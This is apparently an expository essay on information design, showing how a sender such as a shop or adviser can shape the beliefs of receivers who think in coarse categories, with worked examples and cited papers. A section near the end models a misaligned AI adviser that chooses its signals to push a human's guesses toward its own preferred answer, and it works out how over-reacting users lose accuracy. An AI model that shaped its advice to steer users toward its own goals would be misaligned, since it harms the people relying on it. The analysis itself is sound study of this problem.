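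With 1,000 products it could sell 899, and with 10,000 it could sell 8,999. The shop can bring the chance of a sale as close to 0.9 as it likes, but no scheme reaches it exactly. De Clippel and Zhang allow for this by defining the sender's value as a *supremum*, the smallest number that no scheme can exceed, and the concavification still gives 0.9. They guarantee that a best scheme exists if D is continuous, but a staircase is not continuous.

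Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025), whose model builds on de Clippel and Zhang's method, describes this assumption as standard. It is harmless for a rational buyer at the action threshold, who is indifferent, but it does not help with the coarse buyer, who is not indifferent at the border. If 1/3 counts as "low", the coarse buyer acts on 0.3 and strictly prefers not to pay 0.4.

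A real shop would leave a margin anyway, because aiming for 0.35 instead of 1/3 lowers the chance of a sale from 0.9 to about 0.86, whereas falling just short of the border lowers it to zero. De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern for a sender who fears that the receiver may make small errors in either direction. For a prosecutor facing a judge, the safe choice is to aim above the judge's threshold by the size of the largest expected error.

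### Only the corners matter

The border rule also applies to senders with more complicated aims. The receiver takes the same action throughout a category, so the sender's average payoff within it changes linearly with the posterior. The sender therefore loses nothing by replacing a posterior inside the category with a mixture of posteriors at the category's corners. With two states, the corners are the borders between categories and the ends of the scale. For the three-category buyer, the shop only needs to consider the posteriors 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, though it may have to stop just short of a border that belongs to the neighbouring category.

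With three states and categories shaped like polygons, the candidate posteriors are the corners of the polygons. The sender then chooses weights for this finite list so that the posteriors average to the prior, a problem that linear programming can solve. With a rational receiver, the corners come from the borders between actions instead.

Categories can also change which product the shop promotes. Suppose the shop earns 1 from selling the basic version of a product and 1.9 from selling the premium version. A buyer prefers the basic version to nothing once their belief reaches 0.4, and prefers the premium version once it reaches 0.7.

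| Version promoted | Shop's average earnings, rational buyer | Shop's average earnings, coarse buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.3/0.4 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.3/(1/3) × 1 = 0.90 |
| Premium | 0.3/0.7 × 1.9 = 0.81 | 0.3/(2/3) × 1.9 = 0.86 |

The shop should promote the premium version to the rational buyer and the basic version to the coarse buyer. Both versions earn more from the coarse buyer than from the rational one, but the basic version gains more because the medium category starts well below 0.4, whereas the high category starts only slightly below 0.7.

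The shop can tell without drawing the graph whether persuasion is worth attempting. De Clippel and Zhang extend a test from Kamenica and Gentzkow, under which a sender gains from persuasion if there is any information it would want to share. They require D to be continuous, but their proof needs continuity only at the prior. A coarse receiver whose prior lies strictly inside its category meets this weaker condition. If the sender shares the favorable information rarely enough, its absence barely changes the posterior, and the receiver keeps the prior. A shop that cares only about sales therefore gains from persuasion exactly when one of the buyer's representative beliefs leads to a purchase that the prior does not.

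### When one message per action is not enough

A sender facing a rational receiver needs only one message for each action. De Clippel and Zhang show that this *recommendation principle* can fail when the receiver distorts the posterior.

One of their examples uses a receiver who squares the likelihood of the evidence and so reads too much into it. Suppose a technician is advising the owner of a laptop that has one of three equally likely faults. The Bayesian posterior is (0.6, 0.4, 0) after one message and (0.6, 0, 0.4) after another. After squaring and rescaling, the owner puts about 0.69 on the first fault in both cases. If the technician merges the messages, the posterior is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the owner puts about 0.82 on the first fault. An owner who agrees to further tests only when less than 75% sure of the first fault would agree after either separate message, but not after the merged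 one.

Categories can cause the same failure. Suppose a shop sells a warranty for a device. The device may have no fault (state A), a fault that the warranty covers (B) or a fault that it excludes (C). The customer sorts devices only by the probability of A.

| Category | Probability of A | Representative belief: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | below 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average (contains the prior) | 1/3 to below 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
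| Sturdy | 2/3 and above | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

These categories are convex, and each contains its representative belief, so they satisfy Jakobsen's definition. The warranty costs a fifth of what it pays for a covered fault, so the customer buys it if the probability of B is at least 0.2. The customer therefore buys it for "fragile" and "sturdy" devices but not for "average" ones.

The shop can sell to everyone by issuing two kinds of report.

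| | No fault (A) | Covered fault (B) | Excluded fault (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "worn" report | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of a "solid" report | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Posterior after "worn" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Posterior after "solid" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each report appears half the time. Customers who read "worn" consider the device fragile, those who read "solid" consider it sturdy, and both groups buy the warranty. If the shop replaced both reports with the message "buy the warranty", customers would keep their prior belief and nobody would buy it.

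A shop that allows itself only one message per action can sell to at most half of the customers. Its "don't buy" message must leave the device in the average category, so that the customer follows it. If its "buy" message makes devices look sturdy, the probability of A must be at least 2/3 after "buy" and at least 1/3 after "don't buy". These probabilities must average to 0.5, so if w is the share of customers who see "buy",

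(2/3)w + (1/3)(1 − w) ≤ 0.5,

which gives w ≤ 0.5. The shop can reach this limit with posteriors at the two borders. If its "buy" message makes devices look fragile instead, a similar calculation keeps w below 0.5.

A rational customer would also buy at most half the time, since the prior probability of a covered fault is 0.1 and the threshold for buying is 0.2. So using two different messages for the same action doubles the shop's sales to the coarse customer.

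Neither report is informative about covered faults, because their probability is 0.1 after either one. The customer learns only how likely A is compared with C, and fills in the rest from their idea of a typical fragile or sturdy device. Jakobsen describes stereotypes in much the same way, since learning that a person has one attribute can make someone wrongly infer another.

The example is consistent with the Cognizance axiom, which allows the sender to merge messages that lead to the same belief, because "worn" and "solid" lead to the same action through different beliefs. In place of the recommendation principle, the axiom implies that a sender never needs more than one message per category. De Clippel and Zhang add that, whenever a best scheme exists, the sender needs no more messages than there are states.

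### Why two states are safe

*The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) shows that, for receivers whose choice depends only on the posterior, the recommendation principle holds exactly when the posteriors that lead to each action form a convex set. In the warranty example, the posteriors that lead to a purchase form two separate regions on opposite sides of the triangle of beliefs, with the average category between them. Merging a posterior from each region can produce one in the middle, where the receiver does not buy.

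With two states, merging two posteriors that lead a coarse receiver to the same action cannot change that action. The categories are intervals on a line, and each representative belief lies inside its own interval, so as the posterior rises, the representative belief either stays the same or rises. An action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief in between. The posteriors that lead to any one action therefore form an interval, which also contains the posterior produced by merging any two of them.

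De Clippel and Zhang reach the same conclusion for two states and any distortion function that never reverses direction. With three or more states, they prove that the principle fails in some decision problem if D maps three posteriors on a straight line to beliefs that do not lie on a straight line. The three representative beliefs in the warranty example form a triangle, so this result implies that the principle fails in some decision problem with those categories.

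Both properties of the categories matter. The "clear-cut" category described earlier covers beliefs below 0.1 and above 0.9, so it is not convex. If its representative belief were 0.95, a buyer would buy at posteriors of 0.05 and 0.95, but might refuse if the sender merged the two messages into one with a posterior of 0.5. The sender might then need more than one message per action, even with two states.

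Plain recommendations can also fail because people choose inconsistently. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study a receiver who holds the correct posterior but chooses between two actions with random error. The receiver takes the sender's preferred action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βx)), the same formula as in Tang and Ho's model, except that x is now the receiver's expected gain from the action.

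Such a buyer sometimes buys even after bad news, so the way the shop describes products it does not recommend matters. Suppose β = 1 and there are two equally common kinds of bad product, one that would lose the buyer 1 and another 9. If the shop reveals which is which, the buyer buys the first kind 27% of the time and the second almost never, or about 13% overall. If it gives both the same "don't buy" message, the expected loss is 5 and the buyer buys less than 1% of the time.

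When the sender cares only about the receiver's action, Feng and colleagues find that the best scheme pools the better states into one message and reveals each of the others. Using one message per action can reduce the sender's payoff by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states. A shop whose recommender uses two labels could therefore lose sales with either kind of receiver. It would need to give the inconsistent buyer more detail about the products it does not recommend, and use different ways of recommending the same purchase to the warranty customer.

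### Are people who reason less well easier to persuade?

A receiver's mistakes can help or hurt the sender. The sender's ideal receiver believes whatever a message suggests, while the worst never changes their mind. De Clippel and Zhang call it naive to assume, as seems natural, that a sender would prefer a receiver who makes mistakes.

The three-category buyer is easier to persuade than a rational one at some thresholds and harder at others. When the threshold is between 0.3 and 1/3, the shop sells slightly less to the three-category buyer. Above 1/3 and up to 0.5, the medium category begins below the threshold, and the shop sells more. Between 0.5 and 2/3 it sells less, because the shop needs the buyer to reach the high category, which begins above the threshold. It sells more again above 2/3 and up to 5/6, and sells nothing beyond 5/6.

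A sender *unambiguously prefers* one receiver to another if it can do at least as well with that receiver whatever the actions and payoffs. De Clippel and Zhang prove a more general result: if two receivers have different one-to-one distortion functions, the sender unambiguously prefers neither. A distortion function is one-to-one if no two posteriors lead to the same belief. Bayes' rule is one-to-one, so the result also covers comparisons with a rational receiver.

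The proof constructs a problem that favours whichever receiver one chooses. Suppose a posterior b leads Ann to the belief r but Beth to another belief. If Beth can reach r at all, she does so from a different posterior, b′. In the constructed problem, each receiver takes the sender's favoured action only at the belief r, and the sender's payoffs in the different states make this action profitable on average at b but unprofitable at b′. The sender then gains from persuading Ann but not Beth. Swapping their roles gives a problem that favours Beth.

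The theorem covers only one-to-one distortions, so it does not apply to coarse receivers, for whom a whole range of posteriors leads to the same belief. Its conclusion that a distorted receiver and a rational one cannot be ranked still holds for the shop's buyer, since the sender does better with the coarse buyer at a threshold of 0.4 and with the rational buyer at 0.6. But it fails for a receiver with a single category that covers all beliefs, who never moves from the prior. The sender can always do at least as well with a rational receiver, because it could send an uninformative message and get the same action.

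More receivers can be ranked if the sender's aims are narrower. Suppose two coarse buyers have the same prior and the same representative beliefs, but one needs less evidence to enter each category above the prior. A shop that cares only about sales will do at least as well with that buyer as with the other at any price, because every c in the formula p/c is lower or unchanged.

For people who move only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior, de Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who cares only about the action always prefers the one who moves further. Pan and colleagues calculate when such a person becomes impossible to persuade. If the person moves a share α of the way, proof that the product is good takes them from p to p + α(1 − p). This reaches the threshold t only if

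α ≥ (t − p) / (1 − p).

With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.9, a buyer who moves less than six-sevenths of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior never buys. A coarse buyer may also never buy at that threshold, but the two buyers differ at lower thresholds. Partial updating never helps a shop that wants sales, while coarse beliefs help it whenever the category in which the buyer buys begins below the threshold.

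People with *correlation neglect* treat related pieces of evidence as independent. This mistake never makes them harder to persuade, because the sender can always use a single message and do as well as with a rational receiver. A review with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves a rational buyer's belief from 0.3 to about 0.39. A buyer who sees three copies of the review and counts each separately ends up at about 0.59. De Clippel and Zhang cite work by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin showing that, with enough related messages, the sender can come close to its ideal outcome. Receivers with correlation neglect have no distortion function, because their beliefs depend on how the sender divides up the evidence.

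Rankings become less reliable again when the sender cares about the state as well as the action. De Clippel and Zhang describe a manager who can give a new venture to Abe, to Bob or to nobody. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. If Abe runs the venture, he and the manager each gain 1 in good conditions and lose 2 in bad ones. Bob would make the gains and losses larger, so the manager prefers Bob if good conditions seem more than 80% likely. Abe gathers the information and gets nothing unless he is chosen.

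Abe wants to lead the venture only in good conditions, but a rational manager who saw clear evidence of good conditions would choose Bob. Abe's best scheme therefore leaves the manager's belief that conditions are good at either 0 or 0.8, and Abe earns 1/4 on average. If the manager moves only nine-tenths of the way to the Bayesian posterior, Abe can reveal more, raising the higher posterior to 5/6 without losing the job to Bob. His average payoff rises to 3/10, so he benefits from the manager's under-reaction.

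A coarse manager could be even better for Abe. Suppose the manager's highest category begins at 0.6 and has a representative belief of 0.75. Even after proof that conditions are good, the manager acts on a belief of 0.75 and chooses Abe. If the manager chooses no venture in the lowest category, Abe can reveal everything, lead the venture only in good conditions and earn 1/2, the most Abe could get under any arrangement.

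## When more information or finer categories leave the receiver worse off

Abe's coarse manager also gained from their arrangement, earning 1/2 on average compared with 1/4 for a rational manager, because Abe could safely reveal everything. But other coarse receivers lose by taking advice. Advice never leaves a rational buyer worse off on average, but a coarse buyer who follows the shop's recommendations may end up poorer than one who never reads them. Even an adviser who wants the buyer to do well can cause losses by being more precise.

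### What the buyer gets from the shop's best scheme

The shop and the three-category buyer are the same as before. The prior p is 0.3, and the price t is also the buyer's action threshold. Buying yields 1 − t if the product is good and −t if it is bad.

The shop's best chance of a sale is p/c, where c is the category border it aims for. A share c of the purchases turns out well, so each is worth c − t on average, and

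buyer's average gain = (p/c) × (c − t).

With a rational buyer, the shop aims for t itself and the gain is zero at every price above the prior.

| Price | Border the shop aims for | Average gain by the buyer's own beliefs | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.105 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.015 | −0.06 |

At a price of 0.4, the buyer pays 36 for the 90 recommended products in every 100, but only 30 of them are good. The buyer would have paid nothing by ignoring all advice, but a belief of 0.5 makes each recommended product seem worth more than its price.

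Jakobsen assumes that coarse receivers correctly predict their own reactions before any message arrives. Such a buyer would foresee the loss and pay up to 0.06 to avoid the recommendations, but would still buy after reading one.

At a price of 0.6, the categories protect the buyer. The shop has to raise the posterior to 2/3 to make a sale, so more of the recommended products are good than the price requires, and the buyer gains from the difference. A rational buyer would also gain if they could commit to refusing anything below 2/3. But they would have no reason to refuse once a message raised the posterior to 0.61, and the shop knows this. A strict category border works like a commitment that the buyer cannot break. De Clippel and Zhang find something similar in a model of a firm and its customer, where a customer biased against the product may do better on average.

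Strictness helps the buyer only if the seller can meet the standard and still finds it worthwhile. At a price of 0.9, no evidence is enough to persuade this buyer, who therefore misses the gain of 0.03 that a rational buyer would have got from an honest recommender.

The buyer can also be better or worse off if the shop knows about the categories. At a price of 0.4, the buyer loses 0.06 if the shop knows, but would break even if the shop mistook them for a rational buyer. At 0.6, the buyer gains 0.03 if the shop knows, but would buy nothing if the shop made that mistake. Pan and colleagues give an example where the effect also goes either way, for people who move only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. A receiver who moves a fifth of the way earns 1/3 if the sender knows this and nothing if the sender assumes a rational receiver. One who moves a third of the way earns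 0.25 if the sender knows and 0.30 if not.

### Why over-reaction is the dangerous mistake

People who move their beliefs only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior make mistakes too, but advice never leaves them worse off than no advice. At a price of 0.4, a buyer who moves halfway buys only once the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.5. The shop then sells 60 of every 100 products. Half of those sold are good, and the buyer gains 0.06, the same amount that the three-category buyer loses.

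Pan and colleagues prove this guarantee for any number of states and actions. It holds because the evidence is always stronger than the receiver thinks. If a message persuades the receiver to switch from the action they would have taken without advice, the new action is better at a belief between the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Its advantage over the old action changes linearly with belief and was not positive at the prior, so it must be even larger at the Bayesian posterior.

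More information can hurt a person who over-reacts to it. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) imagine a malevolent trader who knows how a person updates but does not see which message they have received. After the message arrives, the trader offers a set of bets, and the person may refuse them all. The trader can make the person's expected loss as large as they like if the person over-reacts to even one message, but cannot cause any expected loss if the person under-reacts to every message.

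The shop example shows how the trader would do it. Under the shop's scheme for a price of 0.4, the true posterior is either 0 or 1/3. Buying is a bad idea in both cases, but the buyer treats 1/3 as 0.5 and buys. If the trader multiplies the stakes by 1,000, the average loss rises from 0.06 to 60, and the offer looks just as attractive to the buyer.

An under-reacting person may also take a bad bet after bad news, because their belief has stayed too close to the prior. But this happens only if the bet already looked good at the prior, so they also take it after good news, and the gains after good news outweigh the losses after bad news. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this safety may be why experiments find under-reaction so often, though the result does not show how people acquired the habit.

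The three-category buyer under-reacts to some messages and over-reacts to others, and the price determines which mistake matters. The buyer under-reacts by treating 0.6 as 0.5, which forces the shop to improve its offer. The buyer over-reacts by treating 2/3 as 5/6. This does no harm at a price of 0.6, since 2/3 is enough to justify buying, but it costs the buyer 0.06 at a price of 0.8. Most coarse receivers over-react to some messages, so they can be exploited in some decision.

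### A well-meaning adviser who should say less

Now suppose an AI adviser's goal is to help the buyer. It gives each product an exact probability of being good. The scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are equally common, so the prior is 0.5. The buyer's category borders are still 1/3 and 2/3, but the representative beliefs are now 1/6, 0.5 and 5/6.

If the buyer were rational, the adviser could not improve on showing every score. The adviser can sometimes do better with this buyer by sending only two messages, one for the two lower scores and one for the two higher ones.

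| Price | Coarse buyer sees exact scores | Coarse buyer sees two messages | Rational buyer sees exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1375 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.0875 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.025 |

The exact scores lead to mistakes in the middle of the scale, because the buyer treats 0.4 and 0.6 as the same belief. At a price of 0.45, they buy both kinds of product and lose 0.05 on each one that scores 0.4. At a price of 0.55, they buy neither and miss a gain of 0.05 on each one that scores 0.6.

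Pooling solves both problems. The lower message has a posterior of 0.25, which the buyer treats as 1/6, and the upper message has a posterior of 0.75, which the buyer treats as 5/6. Both beliefs are wrong but on the correct side of either price. The buyer therefore buys exactly the products that score 0.6 or 0.9 and earns 0.15 or 0.10, depending on the price, just as a rational buyer would.

The same two messages do harm at other prices. At 0.30, a product that scores 0.4 is worth buying, but the buyer can't tell it from the products that score 0.1 because both get the lower message. At 0.80, the upper message leads the buyer to purchase products that are good only 75% of the time, and the buyer would have been better off without advice. The adviser therefore needs to know the decision as well as the categories. At 0.87, no messages would help, because the buyer cannot hold a belief above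 5/6.

### When is more information safe?

One scheme is *more informative* than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if you can produce the second by adding noise to the first, for example by pooling messages. Blackwell showed that a rational person does at least as well with the more informative scheme in every decision. The four scores are more informative than the two messages, but the coarse buyer does worse with them at prices of 0.45 and 0.55.

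Jakobsen works out when the rule still holds. He starts, in Proposition 5, with a payoff curve for the receiver. For each Bayesian posterior b, let v(b) be the true average payoff of the action that the coarse receiver takes at b. The value of a scheme to the receiver is the average of v(b) over the posteriors it produces. This curve resembles the one for the sender's problem, but uses the receiver's payoff.

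Extra information splits a posterior into others that average to it. Such a split never hurts the receiver if v is convex, but some split does if it isn't. At a price of 0.45, v is zero below 1/3 and b − 0.45 from there on, so it drops from zero to about −0.12 at 1/3. Suppose a message produces a posterior of 0.3, and the buyer sensibly refuses. If the adviser splits it into two equally likely messages with posteriors of 0.2 and 0.4, the buyer purchases after the second and loses 0.025 on average across the two.

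At a price of 0.55, v jumps up at 2/3 instead, which also makes it non-convex. With a posterior of 0.7, the buyer buys and gains 0.15. If the adviser splits that message into posteriors of 0.6 and 0.8, the buyer refuses at 0.6 and the average gain falls to 0.125.

Proposition 6 gives an equivalent test for regular categories, those whose representative belief lies strictly inside the category. More information never leaves the receiver worse off if, after every message, a Bayesian limited to the actions the receiver ever takes in this decision could make the same choice.

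The three-category buyer passes this test in only a few cases. If the price is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, they switch from refusing to buying where a Bayesian would. If it is below 1/6 or above 5/6, their list contains a single action, so information can neither hurt nor help them. More information can hurt at every other price except those equal to a representative belief, where the buyer is indifferent and Jakobsen assumes they make the better choice.

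Under Proposition 7, two regular coarse receivers with the same prior benefit from the same improvements in information, in every decision, only if they have the same categories and representative beliefs. So a researcher could, in principle, work out someone's categories by observing when more detailed information makes them worse off.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, also asks when more information never leaves the receiver worse off in any decision, and considers every rule that turns the Bayesian posterior into some other belief. The receiver's belief must not jump as the Bayesian posterior changes, except possibly at certainty, because any other jump makes more information harmful in some decision. Most receivers who hold beliefs in a few categories have such jumps, so more information can leave them worse off.

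When there are two states, there is one kind of non-Bayesian rule under which more information never hurts. Suppose someone tracks probabilities exactly between 0.1 and 0.9 but never holds a belief outside those limits. At any price within the limits, this person decides as a Bayesian would. At any price outside them, they make the same choice whatever they learn. Information never hurts them, although they gain nothing from learning whether a probability is 0.92 or 0.99. With three or more states, this exception disappears. If beliefs change continuously, the only rules under which information never hurts are Bayes' rule and never changing one's mind.

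Under-reaction is therefore safe only in a limited sense. Whitmeyer gives the example of someone who moves only half of the way from a prior of 1/2 to the correct posterior. Advice is never worse than no advice for this person, but more detailed advice can be worse than less. Suppose an action pays 20 in one state and −30 in the other, so it is worth taking if the probability of the first state is at least 0.6. Three equally likely messages have correct posteriors of 0, 5/8 and 7/8. The person turns 5/8 into 9/16 and declines, so they accept only after the 7/8 message and earn about 4.6 on average. If the sender merges the two favorable messages, the correct posterior is 3/4. The person turns it into 5/8 and accepts, which raises the average to 5.

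Whether information hurts the receiver also depends on whose beliefs we use to measure the payoff. Whitmeyer notes that if we use the receiver's own beliefs after the message, some information is always at least as good as none, because the receiver changes their action only if the new one looks better. By that measure, the shop's buyer gains 0.09 at a price of 0.4, so asking users how useful a recommendation seems when they read it would not reveal the loss.

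### Why finer categories need not help

Jakobsen calls one person more *sophisticated* than another if the first person's categories subdivide the second's. Although coarse categories can cause losses, Jakobsen shows in Example 3 that a more sophisticated person can do worse.

In the shop example, two people guess whether a product is good and earn 1 for a correct guess. Both start with a prior of 0.8 that it is good.

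| Bayesian posterior | First person acts on | Second person acts on |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above 0 and below 3/4 | 0.8 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 and above | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second person has split the first person's wide category in two. Suppose that with probability 3/5 a scheme gives a posterior of 2/3 that the product is good, and with probability 2/5 it gives certainty that the product is good. The first person always guesses "good" and is right 80% of the time. The second person treats a posterior of 2/3 as 1/3 and guesses "bad", so they are right only 60% of the time overall. Without any message, both would have been right 80% of the time.

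The first person's category is cruder, but its representative belief happens to be on the correct side of 0.5 for a posterior of 2/3. In this decision, more information never hurts the first person but can hurt the second. Proposition 8 shows that finer categories make a person's payoff more responsive to changes in information, though the payoff can still be lower. If two schemes are equally valuable in every decision to someone with finer categories, leaving ties aside, they are equally valuable to someone with coarser ones.

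A second way to become more Bayesian is to make smaller errors. Jakobsen measures *bias* as the distance between the Bayesian posterior and the belief a person adopts, after scaling both to the same length. Proposition 9 connects bias to exploitation by showing that one person is less biased than another after every message exactly when the first person's worst possible loss compared with a Bayesian is no larger than the second's after every message. The worst possible loss is taken over all decisions with payoffs of limited size.

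We can picture the loss as a bet against a Bayesian who has seen the same message. If the posterior probability of "good" is 1/3 and the buyer acts as if it were 0.5, a bet on "good" at even odds looks fair to the buyer, but they lose a third of their stake on average. If the posterior is 0.45, they lose a tenth on average.

A change that makes the worst case smaller can still make some decisions worse. Suppose a buyer treats every posterior of 0.8 or more as "high", with a representative belief of 5/6. Lowering the border to 2/3 makes the buyer less biased, because posteriors between 2/3 and 0.8 are closer to 5/6 than to the "medium" belief of 0.5. But if the price is 0.75 and the posterior is 0.7, the buyer correctly refuses under the old border, and under the new one buys and loses 0.05.

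Categories that are both finer and less biased can still do harm. A buyer with the usual "high" category, which begins at 2/3, might add a "fairly high" one from 2/3 to 0.77 with a representative belief of 0.72. The belief the buyer acts on is then closer to every posterior in the new category than it was before. But at a price of 0.73 and a posterior of 0.75, the buyer now refuses a purchase that would have gained 0.02 and that the buyer used to make.

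Proposition 10 gives the conditions for a person to do at least as well as before in every decision and after every message. The person must become more sophisticated and less biased, and each new representative belief must have a category to itself, so that it is exactly right whenever the person uses it. A buyer who learned to track every probability from 2/3 to 0.77 precisely would meet these conditions, but adding only a "fairly high" category would not be enough.

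This standard is demanding because it covers every possible decision. Someone who faces only a few kinds of decision may well benefit from an extra category. Jakobsen suggests that people who do not know what decisions they will face might aim to limit their worst-case loss, which would favor categories whose borders are roughly midway between representative beliefs.

### What a misaligned AI leaves its user

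We can work out how much advice from a self-interested sender can help a rational receiver. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a human who must guess n unknown bits and earns a point for every correct guess. An AI knows all the bits, but wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. Like the shop, it commits to a signalling scheme. For example, the bits could represent n products that are good (1) or bad (0), and the AI wants the human to judge as many as possible to be good.

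Let R₀ be the human's expected score without any message, and R the highest expected score under any scheme that is best for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

Guessing the more likely value of each bit gives an R₀ of at least n/2, so R is at most 1.5 times R₀. A rational human can't score less than R₀, because they could ignore the AI.

If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing, because the AI can treat each bit separately and push the belief about it to exactly 1/2, as the shop does with one product. The gain is small if the bits are nearly independent. It is at most ηn when every string of bits is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence.

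Correlation between bits allows larger gains, because a message that leaves one bit at 1/2 may reveal another completely. In an example with six correlated bits, the human scores 3.1 without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The best general limit on the ratio therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

The proof of the upper bound has two main steps. The first is simple accounting. For any bit x and any guess, add one point for the human if the guess is correct and one for the AI if the guess is 1. The total is never more than 1 + x. If S is the AI's expected score and P the expected number of 1s, then

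R + S ≤ n + P.

In the second step, Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can always achieve a fairly high S. The AI draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the human both the true string and the decoy without revealing which is which, so the human considers them equally likely. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the probability of a 1 is 1/2 or more, so the human guesses 1. The AI's best scheme does at least as well as this one, and by the accounting step, this minimum for S implies a maximum for R.

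The second step requires the human to guess 1 whenever the Bayesian posterior is at least 1/2, so it fails for a coarse receiver. Suppose there is one bit, the prior is 0.45, and the human keeps that belief until the posterior reaches 0.9. The decoy no longer works, since the human still guesses 0 at a posterior of 1/2. The AI does best by aiming for a posterior of 0.9, which means recommending 1 half the time and being right in 90% of those cases. When it doesn't recommend 1, the bit is always 0. The human scores 0.95, compared with 0.55 without advice. If the theorem applied, the score could be at most 0.775.

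A human who is too easy to convince can score below the lower limit instead. The shop's usual buyer has a prior of 0.3 and guesses 1 once their posterior reaches 1/3. The AI can therefore recommend 1 up to 90% of the time, and at that rate the buyer's score falls from 0.7 without advice to 0.4.

The accounting step still holds in both examples, because it does not depend on beliefs. In these one-bit examples it holds with equality, so the human makes one fewer correct guess for every extra 1 that the AI obtains. A developer who knew how often users act on an AI's recommendations, and the prior probability that the recommended option is right, could still use the step to calculate an upper limit on users' accuracy. The developer could not tell from this limit whether users would have done better without the AI.

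## Unknown categories and repeated messages

A sender has to know where a coarse buyer's categories begin to exploit or help that buyer. In the example so far, the shop has known this exactly and has sent only one message about each product. Few real senders know their receivers that well, and many send more than one message, such as reminders, updates and second opinions.

### A border in one of two places

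The three-category buyer again has a prior of 0.3, faces a price of 0.4, and buys anything they regard as "medium". Suppose the border between "low" and "medium" is at 1/3 with probability r and at 0.4 otherwise, and the shop doesn't know which.

If the shop aims for a posterior of 0.4, a buyer with either border will follow its recommendation, so the shop sells with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If it aims for 1/3, it can recommend the product with probability 0.9, but only a buyer with the lower border will take it, so the shop sells with probability 0.9r. The riskier target of 1/3 is better only if r is above 5/6.

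Mixing the two targets would not raise the shop's average sales. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who is unsure how the receiver updates can average the payoff curves of all the possible receivers and concavify the result. Here the average curve is 0 up to 1/3, r from there to 0.4, and 1 afterwards. The concavified curve runs straight from the origin to the corner of one of the two steps, whichever gives the steeper line, and the prior lies under that line.

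If the border could be at many points, the shop should choose the posterior b that maximises F(b)/b, where F(b) is the probability that the border is at or below b. If the border is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 0.4, this ratio rises until b reaches 0.4, so the shop should again play safe and choose b = 0.4.

The shop's caution helps a buyer whose border is at 1/3, because that buyer breaks even instead of losing 0.06. At a price of 0.6, the shop needs the "high" category. If it feared a border of 0.7 instead of 2/3, the buyer's average gain would rise from 0.03 to about 0.04.

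### Planning for the worst case

The calculation with r needs a probability for each border, and the shop may have no basis for one. De Clippel and Zhang's robust version of persuasion does without it. For each posterior, they take the sender's payoff from the least favourable belief within a distance ε of that posterior:

V_ε(b) = the lowest payoff at b when the receiver acts on any belief between b − ε and b + ε.

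The concavification of this curve gives the payoff the sender can guarantee. If a buyer with an action threshold of 0.4 might be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the shop aims for a belief of 0.45 and sells with probability 0.67 instead of 0.75.

Guarding against categories this way can lose many sales. The three-category buyer's belief can be as much as 1/6 below the posterior, for instance when proof raises it only to 5/6. At a price of 0.4, a shop that allowed for a shortfall of 1/6 everywhere would aim for a posterior of about 0.57 and sell with probability 0.53. But this buyer over-reacts at the border that matters, and would have bought with probability 0.9. De Clippel and Zhang note that the set of feared beliefs can vary from one posterior to another, so the shop can instead list the possible borders and plan for the worst of them. If the border could be at 1/3 or 0.4, the shop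 aims for 0.4.

A sender might also care about missed opportunities. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, compare two kinds of sender. A *max-min* sender maximises its worst possible payoff. A *regret-minimising* sender minimises the largest possible gap between its payoff and what the best scheme for the actual receiver would have earned. The max-min shop aims for a posterior of 0.4, which leaves it 15 sales short per 100 products if the border is really at 1/3. The regret-minimising shop can reduce its largest shortfall by using two grades of recommendation. It strongly recommends 62.5 products, with a posterior of 0.4, and weakly recommends another 15, with a posterior of 1/3. It then sells 77.5 products if the border is at 1/3 and 62.5 if it is at 0.4, which is 12.5 short of the best result in both cases.

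Gradwohl and colleagues study persuasion when the sender is unsure what the receiver wants and the receiver updates rationally. In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or not, and a recruiter can reject them or offer a short or a long contract. The candidate values a long contract at 1 and a short one at 0.1. If the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate and breaks the tie in the candidate's favour, full disclosure gives the candidate an expected payoff of 0.5. If the recruiter likes the long contract even slightly less, they never offer it, and the candidate's expected payoff is below 0.1 under any disclosure scheme. However, Gradwohl and colleagues prove that in almost every problem with finitely many states and actions, a tiny uncertainty about preferences lowers the sender's payoff very little.

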